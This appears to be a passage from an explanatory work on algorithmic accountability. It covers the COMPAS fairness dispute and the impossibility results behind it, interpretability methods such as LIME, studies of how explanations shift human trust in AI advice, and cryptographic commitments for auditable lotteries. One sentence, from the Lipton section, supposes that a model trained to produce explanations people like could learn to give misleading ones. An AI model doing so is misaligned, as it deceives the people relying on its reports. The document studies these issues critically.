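ProPublica could test COMPAS without seeing its code because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff of Broward County released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, when the county used the scores to help decide whom to release. The journalists matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

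The journalists counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To calculate error rates, they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and compared it with what happened to 7,214 people, of whom these were Black or white:

| Score and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
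|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of the Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those arrested again, 48% of the white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of the Black defendants. Black defendants were also more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and outcomes.

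Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A judge sees the score but does not know what the defendant will do, so the company compared how often Black and white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend. In that group, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, figures that ProPublica had itself reported. Other critics found that Black and white defendants with the same individual score also reoffended at similar rates.

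Some critics objected that 5 was too low a threshold. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

### Why both findings can be true

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that these findings are mathematically connected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction in any group:

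FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who had received a low score.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but had received a higher-risk score.

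The identity follows from counting. Suppose a group contains R people who reoffend and N who do not. The test correctly flags R × (1 − FNR) people, and for each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by N gives the false positive rate. R/N equals p/(1 − p).

ProPublica's counts give:

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants |
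|---|---|---|
| p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR, the product of the last three | 44.8% | 23.5% |

Now suppose that the score had the same PPV (63%) and FNR (28%) for white defendants as for Black defendants. The FPR for white defendants would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27.5%, still far below the 44.8% for Black defendants. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both.

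PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal across the two groups, and Chouldechova set out the options. One is to keep PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates by letting more Black reoffenders receive low scores. In Broward County this would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. Another is to let PPV differ, for example by using a higher threshold for Black defendants. Chouldechova thought this might be preferable in some cases. However, a "high risk" label would then mean something different for each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when reading it.

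The choice matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a rule gave everyone with a medium or high score twelve months in jail and everyone else none, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve 5.4 months on average and white defendants 2.8. No court uses such a crude rule, but the calculation shows how a score with the same predictive value for both groups can still lead to more jail time for people in one group who would not have reoffended.

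*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica's base rates were too high because the journalists misapplied their two-year cut-off, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. PPV does change, because it depends on the mix of people who reoffend and people who don't. If the overall error rates stay at ProPublica's 32% and 37%, the identity implies that PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the mistake made COMPAS look more reliable than it was.

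### Kleinberg and the case of graded scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a single threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for reoffenders: those who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
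- Balance for everyone else: those who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

A risk score can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders, and x the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranged, this is x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, but the right-hand side differs if the base rates do. In that case, calibration can hold in both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

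Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. Their result applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's private estimates. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure.

The theorem holds whether or not the base rates measure crime accurately. COMPAS predicts arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white offenders, some of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% is due to policing, and a score that is well calibrated to arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. ProPublica's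 data cannot show how large this effect is.

Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst had studied this kind of unintended discrimination in hiring, while Citron and Pasquale had described it in credit. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that American employment law offers limited help against it, because an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining finds such predictors. They traced the difficulty to a conflict between two aims of antidiscrimination law, stopping decision-makers from classifying people by race and ending the subordination of disadvantaged groups. Separate COMPAS thresholds for Black and white defendants would serve the second aim but would require classifying defendants by race.

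### What the source code could have settled

Neither side in the Broward County dispute relied on the source code. ProPublica needed only scores and outcomes, as in the outside audits of advertising, and Chouldechova's identity has no term for the formula. If Northpointe had published every weight, the four counts for each group would have been the same. Publication also could not have settled whether to compare defendants with the same score or defendants with the same outcome, because that depends on what a court owes to people who will not reoffend.

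Rodríguez, however, could have seen immediately from published weights how question 19 affected his score, and Loomis could have seen how the program used his sex. Publishing the weights would also have let people debate the choice of factors. Just before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but did not say how much either counted. In 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder had warned that using such factors in sentencing could undermine individual justice. Question 19 raises a similar concern because it asks for an evaluator's opinion, although COMPAS already uses the prisoner's official disciplinary record. Statistics on thousands of defendants are poorly suited to finding either kind of fault, since a mistake in one person's file hardly affects the averages.

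Some evidence also suggests that courts could do without secret formulas. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS. Anyone could check a published formula with four inputs by hand. It would still produce unequal error rates for groups with different base rates, but a defendant could find a wrong entry and calculate how much it had changed his score.

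The Wisconsin ruling left the trade secret intact. In its notice *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the vendor, equivant, presents the decision as confirmation that the state can continue to use COMPAS in sentencing. Ten years later, Wexler (2026) wrote in *AI in Criminal Justice* that AI tools guide decisions at every stage from policing to parole, and that developers still refuse to show defendants how the tools work.

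## A digit recogniser, a spam filter and the limits of disclosure

Glenn Rodríguez could have learned from a published weight how much question 19 had raised his parole score. Disclosure is less useful when a decision depends on thousands of weights. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) demonstrates this with two small programs, a neural network that reads handwritten digits and a filter that separates spam from ordinary email. Nothing about either program was hidden, and Burrell could inspect the numbers inside them, but she could not find the kind of reason a person would give for the same decision.

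### The digit recogniser

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple calculating units. The digit recognisers that teachers use in programming courses often take an image 20 pixels wide and 20 high, which gives 400 inputs, one for the amount of ink in each pixel. Suppose the next layer has 25 units. Programmers call these hidden units because they are neither the input nor the answer. Each one computes

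h = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀

Each x is the ink in one pixel, each w is the weight the unit gives that pixel, and b is a constant. The value h tends towards 1 when the ink falls mostly on pixels with positive weights, and towards 0 when it falls mostly on pixels with negative weights. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the 25 hidden values in the same way, and the network picks the digit with the highest output. Training sets all 10,285 weights and constants.

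Arranging a hidden unit's 400 weights as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones, shows what the unit responds to. Burrell found that the network did not divide the task into the parts a teacher would use to describe a 7 or a 9, such as a horizontal bar, a closed loop or a diagonal stroke. The network did not need such parts, because training only reduces the number of wrong answers. A second network that starts from different random weights will usually end up with different hidden units and read digits about as well. Anyone with the full list of weights could repeat the calculation by hand, in 10,250 multiplications, and still have no simple account of why the network reads a particular scrawl as a 7.

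### The spam filter

Burrell's spam filter is simpler. It ignores grammar and word order and treats an email as a list of words. Training gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of spam. The filter adds up the weights of the words in the email and marks it as spam if the total passes a threshold. A basic credit score uses the same kind of weighted sum.

One of her examples was the Nigerian 419 scam, named after a section of Nigeria's criminal code. A stranger offers the reader a share of a fortune in return for help moving it abroad. Suppose such an email contains 80 words that the filter knows, their weights add up to 1.6, and the threshold for spam is 1. If the largest weight is 0.3, removing any one word would still leave the email above the threshold. The weights account for the total exactly, but no single word is the reason for the decision, and ordinary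 words such as "our" may count for as much as "money".

A person would say the email is spam because a stranger is promising a fortune to cheat the reader. Burrell thought people recognise spam by genre in this way. The filter has no entry for strangers or promises, and it would give the email the same score if someone shuffled the words.

The complaints about secrecy still stand, but this adds another difficulty. Published weights let an outsider check a calculation, as the Houston teachers wanted to do, or look for a forbidden input. But a borrower who could dispute the statement "you missed a payment in March" can do very little with 2,000 small weights, even if every one is accurate. Burrell's remedies therefore went beyond disclosure and simpler models. One was to test for discriminatory effects without trying to explain how they arise, according to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary*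 (2019).

### Ananny and Crawford on transparency

Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, and Kate Crawford extended the argument from machine learning to transparency in general. Their article *Seeing without knowing*, which appeared online in December 2016, describes ten limits of transparency as a way of holding systems to account. Five of them fit problems that courts and researchers had already met:

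- Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. Idaho's hearing officers could not change a disability budget, however clearly a participant showed that the formula was wrong.
- An organisation can bury the important facts by releasing too much, as with the thirty million pages of documents in Pasquale's account of obfuscation.
- Transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and use the information. In Idaho that work cost about $50,000.
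- People can see a system without understanding it, as with Burrell's hidden units.
- Systems change. The job ads that AdFisher recorded in May 2014 had nearly disappeared by July, so a description of the system in one month may not fit the next.

Ananny and Crawford proposed that investigators look across a system instead of only inside it, and they counted people and institutions as part of the system along with the software. For a parole score, that would include the designers who chose the questions, the evaluator who fills in the form, the police whose arrests supply the outcomes, and the board that reads the result. Rodríguez's case supports this approach, because reading the program would not have revealed that a known mistake stayed on his file.

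The approach is harder to turn into a legal duty. A court needs a specific defendant and a specific remedy to order, and an account that spreads responsibility across a whole network can give each member an excuse. The 2018 article *Transparent to whom* makes the narrower and easier to apply argument that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Publication is more useful when someone like the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers is ready to examine what is published.

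### What researchers meant by interpretability

Computer scientists were meanwhile trying to build models that people could understand, but they did not agree on what this meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's answers without necessarily showing how it reached them. He then divided transparency into three properties, which Burrell's two programs have to different degrees:

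| Property | What it requires | Spam filter | Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can take in the whole model and work through it in a reasonable time | No, if it has thousands of words | No |
| Decomposability | Each part has a plain meaning | Yes, each weight belongs to a word | The pixels do, but the hidden units do not |
| Algorithmic transparency | Researchers understand how training behaves, for example that it reaches a single solution | Largely, for a linear model | No |

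The table shows why the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is too simple. Lipton argued that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a plainly labelled weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

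He also argued that people wanted interpretability because a model's measured accuracy often leaves out something they care about. He cited a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept them alive.

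People cannot show how their own brains work either, and Lipton compared human explanations to post-hoc ones, though the comparison did not reassure him. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify decisions that were really due to racial or gender discrimination, and a program trained to produce explanations that people like could learn to give similarly misleading ones.

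### LIME

The best-known post-hoc method of the period was LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, began from much the same observation as Burrell. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it by inspecting the weights. LIME therefore builds a small model that imitates the large one around a single case:

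1. It divides the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some of the pieces removed at random.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the answers.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original case.
5. It fits a weighted sum that uses only a few of the pieces, choosing the weights that best match the recorded answers, with close copies counting most.
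6. It shows the user those few pieces and their weights.

If f is the original model, g is the small one and π is a copy's closeness to the original case, the fifth step minimises the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the copies. Take an email with only two words that matter, "transfer" and "confidential", and invented results:

| Version of the email | Filter's probability of spam | Closeness | Small model's estimate |
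|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| "Transfer" only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| "Confidential" only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Neither word | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

The best fit gives "transfer" a weight of 0.52 and "confidential" a weight of 0.42. It is nearly right about the email and about the versions with one word missing, but it gives an impossible negative probability when both are missing. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted such errors because they required an explanation to be faithful only near the case being explained. The two weights also don't show that the effect of one word depends on the other. "Transfer" raises the probability by 0.2 on its own and by 0.6 when "confidential" is present.

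LIME was good at exposing certain mistakes. One classifier separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The classifier's accuracy on web pages about the same subjects was only 57%.

In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures that all had snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the students had all taken a machine learning course, the fault was easy to see once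 highlighted, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The students were also judging a whole model, whereas a loan officer has to decide whether to trust a model's prediction about one applicant.

### How to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted stronger evidence than a researcher's sense that an explanation looked reasonable. They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and described three levels of testing:

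- Application-grounded tests use real experts doing the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations.
- Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks that lay people can do. A participant might see an explanation and an input, then try to predict the model's answer.
- Functionally grounded tests use no people. A researcher measures some stand-in for clarity, such as the number of rules, which is only convincing if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer rules better.

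They thought a system needed an explanation only when its designers could not write down everything they wanted from it, such as fairness or safety in unforeseen conditions. People could do without an explanation where mistakes had no serious consequences, or where long use had shown that the system worked. Their examples included sorting mail by postal code, which would suit Burrell's digit recogniser, and ad servers. The ad server example is harder to accept after Sweeney's study of arrest ads shown beside Black-identifying names.

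### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this effort was misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that designers should, from the start, use models that people can read. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

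An explanation that predicts a model's answers correctly may still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so a small model could imitate a risk score by using race even if the score never did. Rudin accused ProPublica of misdescribing COMPAS in this way, because it had included race in a model fitted to the COMPAS scores. Her criticism applies to any claim that COMPAS itself used race, but not to ProPublica's counts of people who received high scores and were not arrested again.

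Her main evidence also came from Broward County. A program called CORELS searched for the list of rules that minimised

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The resulting model predicts a new arrest within two years if a man is 18 to 20 years old, if a person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or if a person of any age has more than three. Otherwise it predicts none. Rudin reported that these three rules were as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

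She proposed that the law forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require companies to report how well a readable model performs. She conceded that such models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a formula that anyone can copy. COMPAS illustrates the commercial problem. By her account, human experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

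Lipton had answered this general position two years earlier. He warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks, and that demanding transparency to win doctors' trust might get in the way of better medicine. His reply is most convincing for images and language, where no short list of rules can do what a large neural network does. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files, benefit forms and criminal records, which are the data behind most of the disputes over scoring. Even her stricter proposal would allow a black box that performed better than any interpretable model.

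### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Recent experiments suggest that explanations make people follow a system more often, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw only predictions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the model was wrong.

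In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 240 people who judged used-car prices with a system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 62.4% to 65.4%, entirely because people accepted more good advice. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photograph and its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people caught 25.0% of the system's errors instead of 37.5%, although agreement did not indicate whether the system was right.

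One possible reason is that people do not read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed this was wrong.

Experts sometimes do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An average gain like this could come from accepting more correct predictions, as it did with the used cars. Another 2025 study, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, analysed wrong predictions separately. Users' confidence in these cases fell further when they saw explanations, but the result was too uncertain to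 be conclusive.

The broadest evidence comes from medical imaging, where *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made using AI safer, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong, and two of those found a benefit. In one of the better experiments, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the scan. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the surgeons made to their answers because of the highlighting were mistakes.

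Explanations that make a doctor compare alternatives look more promising. Ud Din and colleagues describe one design that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another that shows similar past cases. The studies of these designs were the two that found a safety benefit, but they involved only 10 and 16 clinicians.

All of these experiments tested people using a system's advice. A rejected borrower or a prisoner refused parole must instead find a mistake in a decision that someone else has already made. In 2016 Lipton observed that researchers had published little on whether explanations help people contest a decision, and experiments on how well doctors and car buyers follow advice do not test this.

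## The visa lottery and proof without disclosure

An explanation doesn't help someone who has lost a lottery, because a fair draw picks winners at random. She can only ask whether the draw was honest. Kroll and colleagues took up that question in *Accountable Algorithms*, published in its final form in 2017. They wanted an agency to be able to prove that it had followed its own rules, even if the rules, the data or the individual decisions had to stay secret. Their main example was the Diversity Visa Lottery, which gives green cards to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States.

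They called the property they wanted to prove procedural regularity. An agency has it if:

- it applied the same rule to everyone;
- it fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controlled any random numbers that the decision used.

The idea comes from due process. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman suing a railroad had received it because the laws that settled her rights applied to everyone in her position and weren't written for her case.

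### Why publishing the code is not enough

Citron had wanted vendors to publish their source code. Kroll and colleagues gave four reasons why this often cannot establish procedural regularity.

Some secrecy is necessary. If a tax authority publishes the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders will keep those signs out of their returns. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and the private data used to make a decision.

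Even experts may also be unable to check code that wasn't designed for review. In a machine learning system, the source code may contain only the training method, while the rule that decides cases is in the weights.

The third difficulty is randomness. A computer usually gets its random numbers from its surroundings. In a post for the London School of Economics, Kroll listed the time of day, disk and network activity, and mouse movements as sources. Nobody can recreate those conditions afterwards, so running a lottery's code again will pick different winners. A reviewer who reads the code can confirm that it calls for a random draw, but can't tell whether the agency's winners came from a single honest run.

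Finally, some programs adjust themselves after every decision, so a published rule may quickly become obsolete. An agency could partly address this by keeping a dated copy of every version, provided that outsiders could tell whether it had altered the copies.

### Shopping for a seed

A program can calculate all the random numbers it needs from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same winners, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. But an official who chooses the seed can secretly try many and announce only the one whose winners he prefers.

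Suppose that 1% of entrants win and the official has a favourite. The favourite loses under any one seed with probability 0.99, and under all of k unrelated seeds with probability 0.99ᵏ. The chance that at least one seed works is therefore 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| Seeds tried | Chance that the favourite wins under at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Someone could rig the lottery for even three favourites by trying seeds until all three win. About one seed in a million does this, so a million attempts will find one about 63% of the time. A computer can try that many in minutes, while officials drawing balls from a drum can make only a few draws an hour. The fraud leaves no trace in the code or the results, because the announced seed produces the announced winners.

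### A lottery with ten entrants

Kroll and colleagues proposed four tools, and a lottery small enough to work by hand shows what each of them does. Ten people, numbered 1 to 10, compete for two places. The seed, K, is also a number from 1 to 10. The program multiplies each entrant's number by K, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. The two entrants with the lowest remainders win. If K is 4, entrants 3 and 6 win:

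| Entrant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Software verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. For instance, we can prove that the toy lottery never produces a tie. If entrants m and n had the same remainder, K × (m − n) would be a multiple of 11. This is impossible because 11 is prime, K is at most 10, and m and n differ by at most 9. The same argument shows that each entrant wins under exactly two of the ten seeds, so everyone has a one in five chance if the seed is random, and test runs could add nothing to this proof.

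Engineers have verified flight software at Airbus and an operating system core called seL4 in this way, though with computer tools and far longer proofs. The work is expensive, needs specialists, and shows only that a program meets its specification. If a statute promised three places and the specification said two, a program proved to meet the specification would still break the law.

### Sealing the rule in advance

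A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see. To commit to a file m, the agency picks a long random string r, the opening key, and publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The result is tiny, typically no more than 256 bytes however large the file, and the agency can print it in a newspaper or the *Federal Register* to establish the date. When it later releases m and r, anyone can recompute c and compare.

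A good commitment is hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m. This requires the opening key. If the toy lottery's officials published a hash of the seed alone, anyone could find the seed by hashing the numbers 1 to 10 and seeing which result matched. A good commitment is also binding, meaning that the agency cannot find a different file and key that produce the same c. An agency that has committed to a discriminatory program therefore cannot replace it with a neutral one after someone sues.

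The agency can still refuse to open its cryptographic commitment, or the commitment may turn out to contain meaningless data. Kroll and colleagues suggested that a court could then presume that the contents were unfavorable to the agency, as American courts may do when a party destroys electronic evidence. In a lottery, that sanction would have to be severe, because an official who dislikes the winners could claim to have lost the key and ask for a new draw, and could repeat this until a random seed produced the winners the official wanted.

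### Proving a match without opening the envelopes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The textbook illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind examiner who cannot tell them apart. The examiner hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and would be right half the time. If they repeat the test 20 times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The examiner is eventually convinced that the colours differ, but she never learns which ball is red.

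Cryptographers can do something similar for computer programs. They break a program down into simple arithmetic steps, and the prover shows that the hidden numbers at each step are consistent with one another. A published proof has no examiner to pose random challenges, so a hash function usually generates them.

In Kroll's scheme, the agency makes three commitments for each decision:

- A seals the decision policy, f.
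- B seals the input data, x.
- C seals the outcome, z.

The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that z = f(x), meaning that applying the policy in A to the data in B gives the outcome in C. If everyone's record contains the same A, the agency used the same policy for everyone. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the agency to open the envelopes, under a protective order if necessary.

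Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, had described an application to airport security in 2012. The software always selects travellers on a secret list for a search, and selects everyone else with 5% probability. A traveller can receive proof that her search was proper without learning whether she was selected from the list or by chance. If one traveller in 1,000 is on the list, then among 100,000 travellers the list accounts for 100 searches and chance for 4,995, so being searched reveals very little about whether a traveller is on the list.

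A proof of this kind would have answered the one claim that survived in the Houston teachers' lawsuit. SAS could have committed to its method and proved that each teacher's score followed from it, while keeping its code secret. The proof would not have revealed that the software understated its margin of error, as the teachers' expert concluded, because the software would have made that mistake consistently. Kroll and colleagues also described proofs about the policy itself, for example that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have used such a proof when neither side could explain how COMPAS treated Eric Loomis's sex.

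Wexler, who had argued against trade secrets in criminal trials, later worked with cryptographers on proof without disclosure. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) collected situations in which someone must expose information to prove a point about it. A borrower hands over personal records to show that she qualifies for a loan, and a company reveals its secrets to a possible partner who may decline the deal and use them.

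### A seed that nobody controls

The remaining tool is a fair way to choose the seed. Felten's version, which he worked through in 2012 before joining Kroll and colleagues on the article, combines a secret number with a public one. In the toy lottery, it works like this:

1. The officials choose a secret digit R from 0 to 9 and publish a commitment to it. Say R is 7.
2. They roll a ten-sided die in public. It shows Q, say 6.
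3. They add the two numbers, keep the last digit and add 1. Here 7 + 6 is 13, the last digit is 3, and K is 4.
4. They run the draw and announce that entrants 3 and 6 have won.
5. They open the commitment, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Suppose an official wants entrant 8 to win, which happens only if the seed K is 3 or 7. Once she has committed to R = 7, she gets one of those seeds only if the die shows 5 or 9, so entrant 8 has the same one in five chance as everyone else. If she could pick R after seeing the die show 6, she would choose 6 and get K = 3. She could also cheat by renumbering the entrants after the roll and giving her friend number 3. The officials must therefore commit to both R and the numbered list before they roll the die.

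Public randomness has its own weaknesses. Someone can weight a die, or chill certain lottery balls and pick them out by touch. The 1969 US military draft lottery selected some months' birthdays more often than others, though nobody had rigged it. The US standards agency NIST publishes fresh random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the National Security Agency very probably planted a backdoor in an earlier NIST standard. Kroll and colleagues recommended mixing several sources, including a number that each applicant enters on the form. The mixture is random if at least one source is random and nobody can choose a contribution after seeing the others.

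The agency must then prove that the draw used the seed. An employee of the association that ran the American "Hot Lotto" game installed software on the machine that controlled the draw, and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. He received a ten-year prison sentence in 2015.

### The diversity visa lottery and the failed draw

The State Department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth and puts each region's applicants in random order. A formula based on recent immigration determines how many people to take from the top of each list. Those people can receive visas if they pass later screening.

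Some applicants suspect that the government chooses people it favours. This suspicion can endanger winners, because people at home may take a win as evidence of secret work for the United States. The department must therefore convince even people who never entered that the lottery is fair. Yet it cannot publish the list of entrants for everyone to check, since many applicants do not want it known that they applied.

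In 2011 the software that drew the winners for the 2012 visas picked 90% of them from entries submitted on the first two days of a 30-day registration period, CBS News reported. Had entries arrived evenly, those two days would have supplied about 7%. The State Department blamed a programming error by its own staff. In its *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program*, it declared the results void because they were not a fair, random selection. In a memorandum that October, the department's deputy inspector general wrote that the bureau in charge had run the lottery again, which caused great stress to people it had already told they had won (Geisel (2011), in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*).

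In Kroll and colleagues' redesign, the department would publish a commitment to its software far in advance and another to all the applications. A public ceremony or a group of independent organisations would supply part of the seed. The department would announce the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications and seed, had chosen them. An oversight body would later check that the source code did what the statute required.

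The cryptographic proof alone would not have caught the 2011 error. The department would have committed to the faulty program and run it correctly, so the proof would have been valid. To catch the error, someone would have had to check the source code or verify that an entry's date did not affect its chances. The redesign would have made auditors certain that the program they were examining was the one that made the draw.

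### What a valid proof leaves out

Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that a lottery's operator could add fake entrants. Suppose a million real people compete for 10,000 places and an official adds 100,000 fake names. About 909 of them will win, and the official can give those places to anyone. Each real applicant's chance falls from 1% to 0.91%, which nobody would notice.

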